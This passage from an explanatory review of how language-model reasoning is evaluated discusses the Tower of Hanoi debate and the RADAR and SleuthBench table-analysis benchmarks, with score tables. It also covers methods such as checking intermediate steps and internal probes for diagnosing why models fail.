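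The evidence does not show that these models cannot reason. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same size on two puzzles. This suggests that carrying out the steps was a large part of the difficulty, as it was for the SciTaRC questions about scientific tables. Malek and colleagues also quote OpenAI's report that o1, the model that miscounted words in long paragraphs, ranked among the top 500 students in the United States in a qualifier for the national mathematics olympiad. The model's abilities are uneven, and a single long task is a poor test of all of them.

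If a model fails a fair test on cases of a given length, that refutes the claim that it gives correct answers on new cases of that length under the same conditions. The failure does not show that the model lacks the right process, because a person who knows how to multiply would also make mistakes when multiplying two 50-digit numbers.

### Working by hand and writing code

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy in a small number of trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the program is a textbook example, which models have probably memorised, and that letting models use tools would not test step-by-step execution. They compare using tools to a student wanting to use software in an integration exam.

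Carrying out a query by hand and writing one for a computer to run are different abilities. To find the total stock in the `goods` table, a model with Python can write `goods["stock"].sum()` without reading any of the numbers. If the test asks the model to execute an SQL query, a model with access to a database only has to copy the query into it. A score on generated tables is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher reports whether the model could run code.

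Access to code can matter more than the choice of model. For *RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), data scientists wrote 53 questions about real tables. They also wrote programs that inject five kinds of flaw into those tables and compute the correct answer from a repaired table. A missing body-mass index, for example, may be recoverable from a person's height and weight, while a taxi ride that ends before it begins should perhaps be dropped. The prompt warned the models about all five kinds of flaw.

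| Table | GPT-4.1 without code | GPT-4.1 with code | o4-mini without code | o4-mini with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17.0% | 98.1% | 83.0% | 100% |
| Missing data | 13.2% | 37.7% | 49.1% | 50.9% |
| Bad values | 11.3% | 41.5% | 58.5% | 54.7% |
| Outliers | 6.2% | 60.4% | 56.2% | 83.3% |
| Inconsistent formatting | 28.3% | 73.6% | 73.6% | 79.2% |
| Inconsistent logic | 12.5% | 30.4% | 32.1% | 41.1% |

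With code, o4-mini answered every question on the clean tables correctly. Its widely quoted drop of 59 points is for tables with inconsistent logic, the worst of the five flaws. Its average across all five was about 62%, a drop of 38 points. Code raised GPT-4.1's score on clean tables by 81 points but hardly helped o4-mini with missing data or bad values. With code, accuracy stayed about the same as tables grew, whereas without code it fell to nearly zero on tables of 16,000 tokens.

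Gu and colleagues encouraged the data scientists to draw on failures they had seen in leading models, so the tables are probably harder than typical flawed ones. Code also gives models new shortcuts. Some applied a generic routine, such as deleting every row with a missing value, without identifying the problem. This may be why o4-mini with code scored 68% when the correct repair was to delete rows but 45% when it had to work out a value.

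Executing SQL does not require deciding what to compute, which is the step these models failed. *SleuthBench* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, 2026) tests that step with newer models. A program takes a public table of 1,000 rows and plants a pattern in it. For instance, it may make the outcome peak at a middle value of one column and fall on either side. A separate program checks that the pattern is detectable and that no other column fits the description equally well. The model then has to name the column and locate the peak to within 5%. Knowing the original table is not enough to answer.

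Six models each answered 140 questions with Python. Some questions were about problems in the data, such as which column marks corrupted rows, and others were about how the columns affect the outcome.

| Model | All questions | Effects on the outcome | Problems in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.0% | 71.9% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.0% | 51.6% | 85.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67.1% | 45.3% | 85.5% |
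| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.7% | 34.4% | 82.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.3% | 29.7% | 84.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50.7% | 18.8% | 77.6% |
| All six | 64.6% | 41.9% | 83.8% |

The models were about equally good at finding problems in the data but differed greatly on questions about effects. GPT-5.6 Sol got 46 of the 64 right and Claude Fable 5 got 29, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

Jia and colleagues asked every question twice, in data-science terms and in business terms. On questions about effects, the models scored 51.0% on the data-science wording and 32.8% on the business wording, although the tables and answers were the same. The data-science wording often names the analysis to run. With the business wording, the model has to choose the analysis, and a sensible choice may be marked wrong if it differs from the one the designers had in mind.

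They then gave the models ready-made statistics and fitted effects for each table. Accuracy on questions about effects rose from 41.9% to 68.0%, and the gap between the two wordings shrank to about six points. The models could therefore use the right evidence much more often than they could find it. Supplying one part of the solution and measuring the change, as Shojaee and colleagues did by putting the method in the prompt, shows more about a failure than the score alone.

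### Evidence beyond accuracy

**Intermediate steps.** An SQL generator can record the result after each clause. For the original `goods` query, four rows remain after WHERE, and the shelf totals are 15 and 27 after GROUP BY. If the model writes out its working, a program can find the first step that differs from this record. A wrong set of rows suggests a problem with reading or filtering, and a wrong total from the right rows suggests a problem with arithmetic. *LEAD* (2026) has the model write down both its move and the resulting position in the Tower of Hanoi, which similarly separates choosing the wrong move from updating the position wrongly.

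The Prolog results suggest that a model's written steps do not always produce its answer. A researcher can test this by changing the 27 in the steps to 37 and letting the model continue. If the final answer contains 37, the model relied on the steps. If it contains 27, the model either ignored them or checked them against the table.

Two models with the same score can fail in different ways. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's wrong answers on the deepest Prolog proofs were nearly all "unprovable", which suggests that the model was defaulting to that answer. This pattern would not have been visible in its total score. For tables, a researcher can count how many wrong answers match those that likely shortcuts would give. Ordinary slips would rarely match, so frequent matches would suggest a shortcut.

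Only internal measurements bear directly on reasoning, if reasoning means an internal process. With access to a model's weights, a researcher can train a small program, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether a given row passes the filter. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, the researcher has to alter the activity for a row that fails the filter so that it resembles the activity for a row that passes, and see whether the model then adds the row's value to the total.

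Shojaee and colleagues could use the commercial models only through the companies' online services, so they could not examine the models' internal workings. With an open model, a researcher could test Raju and Netrapalli's explanation by checking whether attention to the matching rows becomes less accurate as the table grows, and whether correcting that attention restores the right answers.
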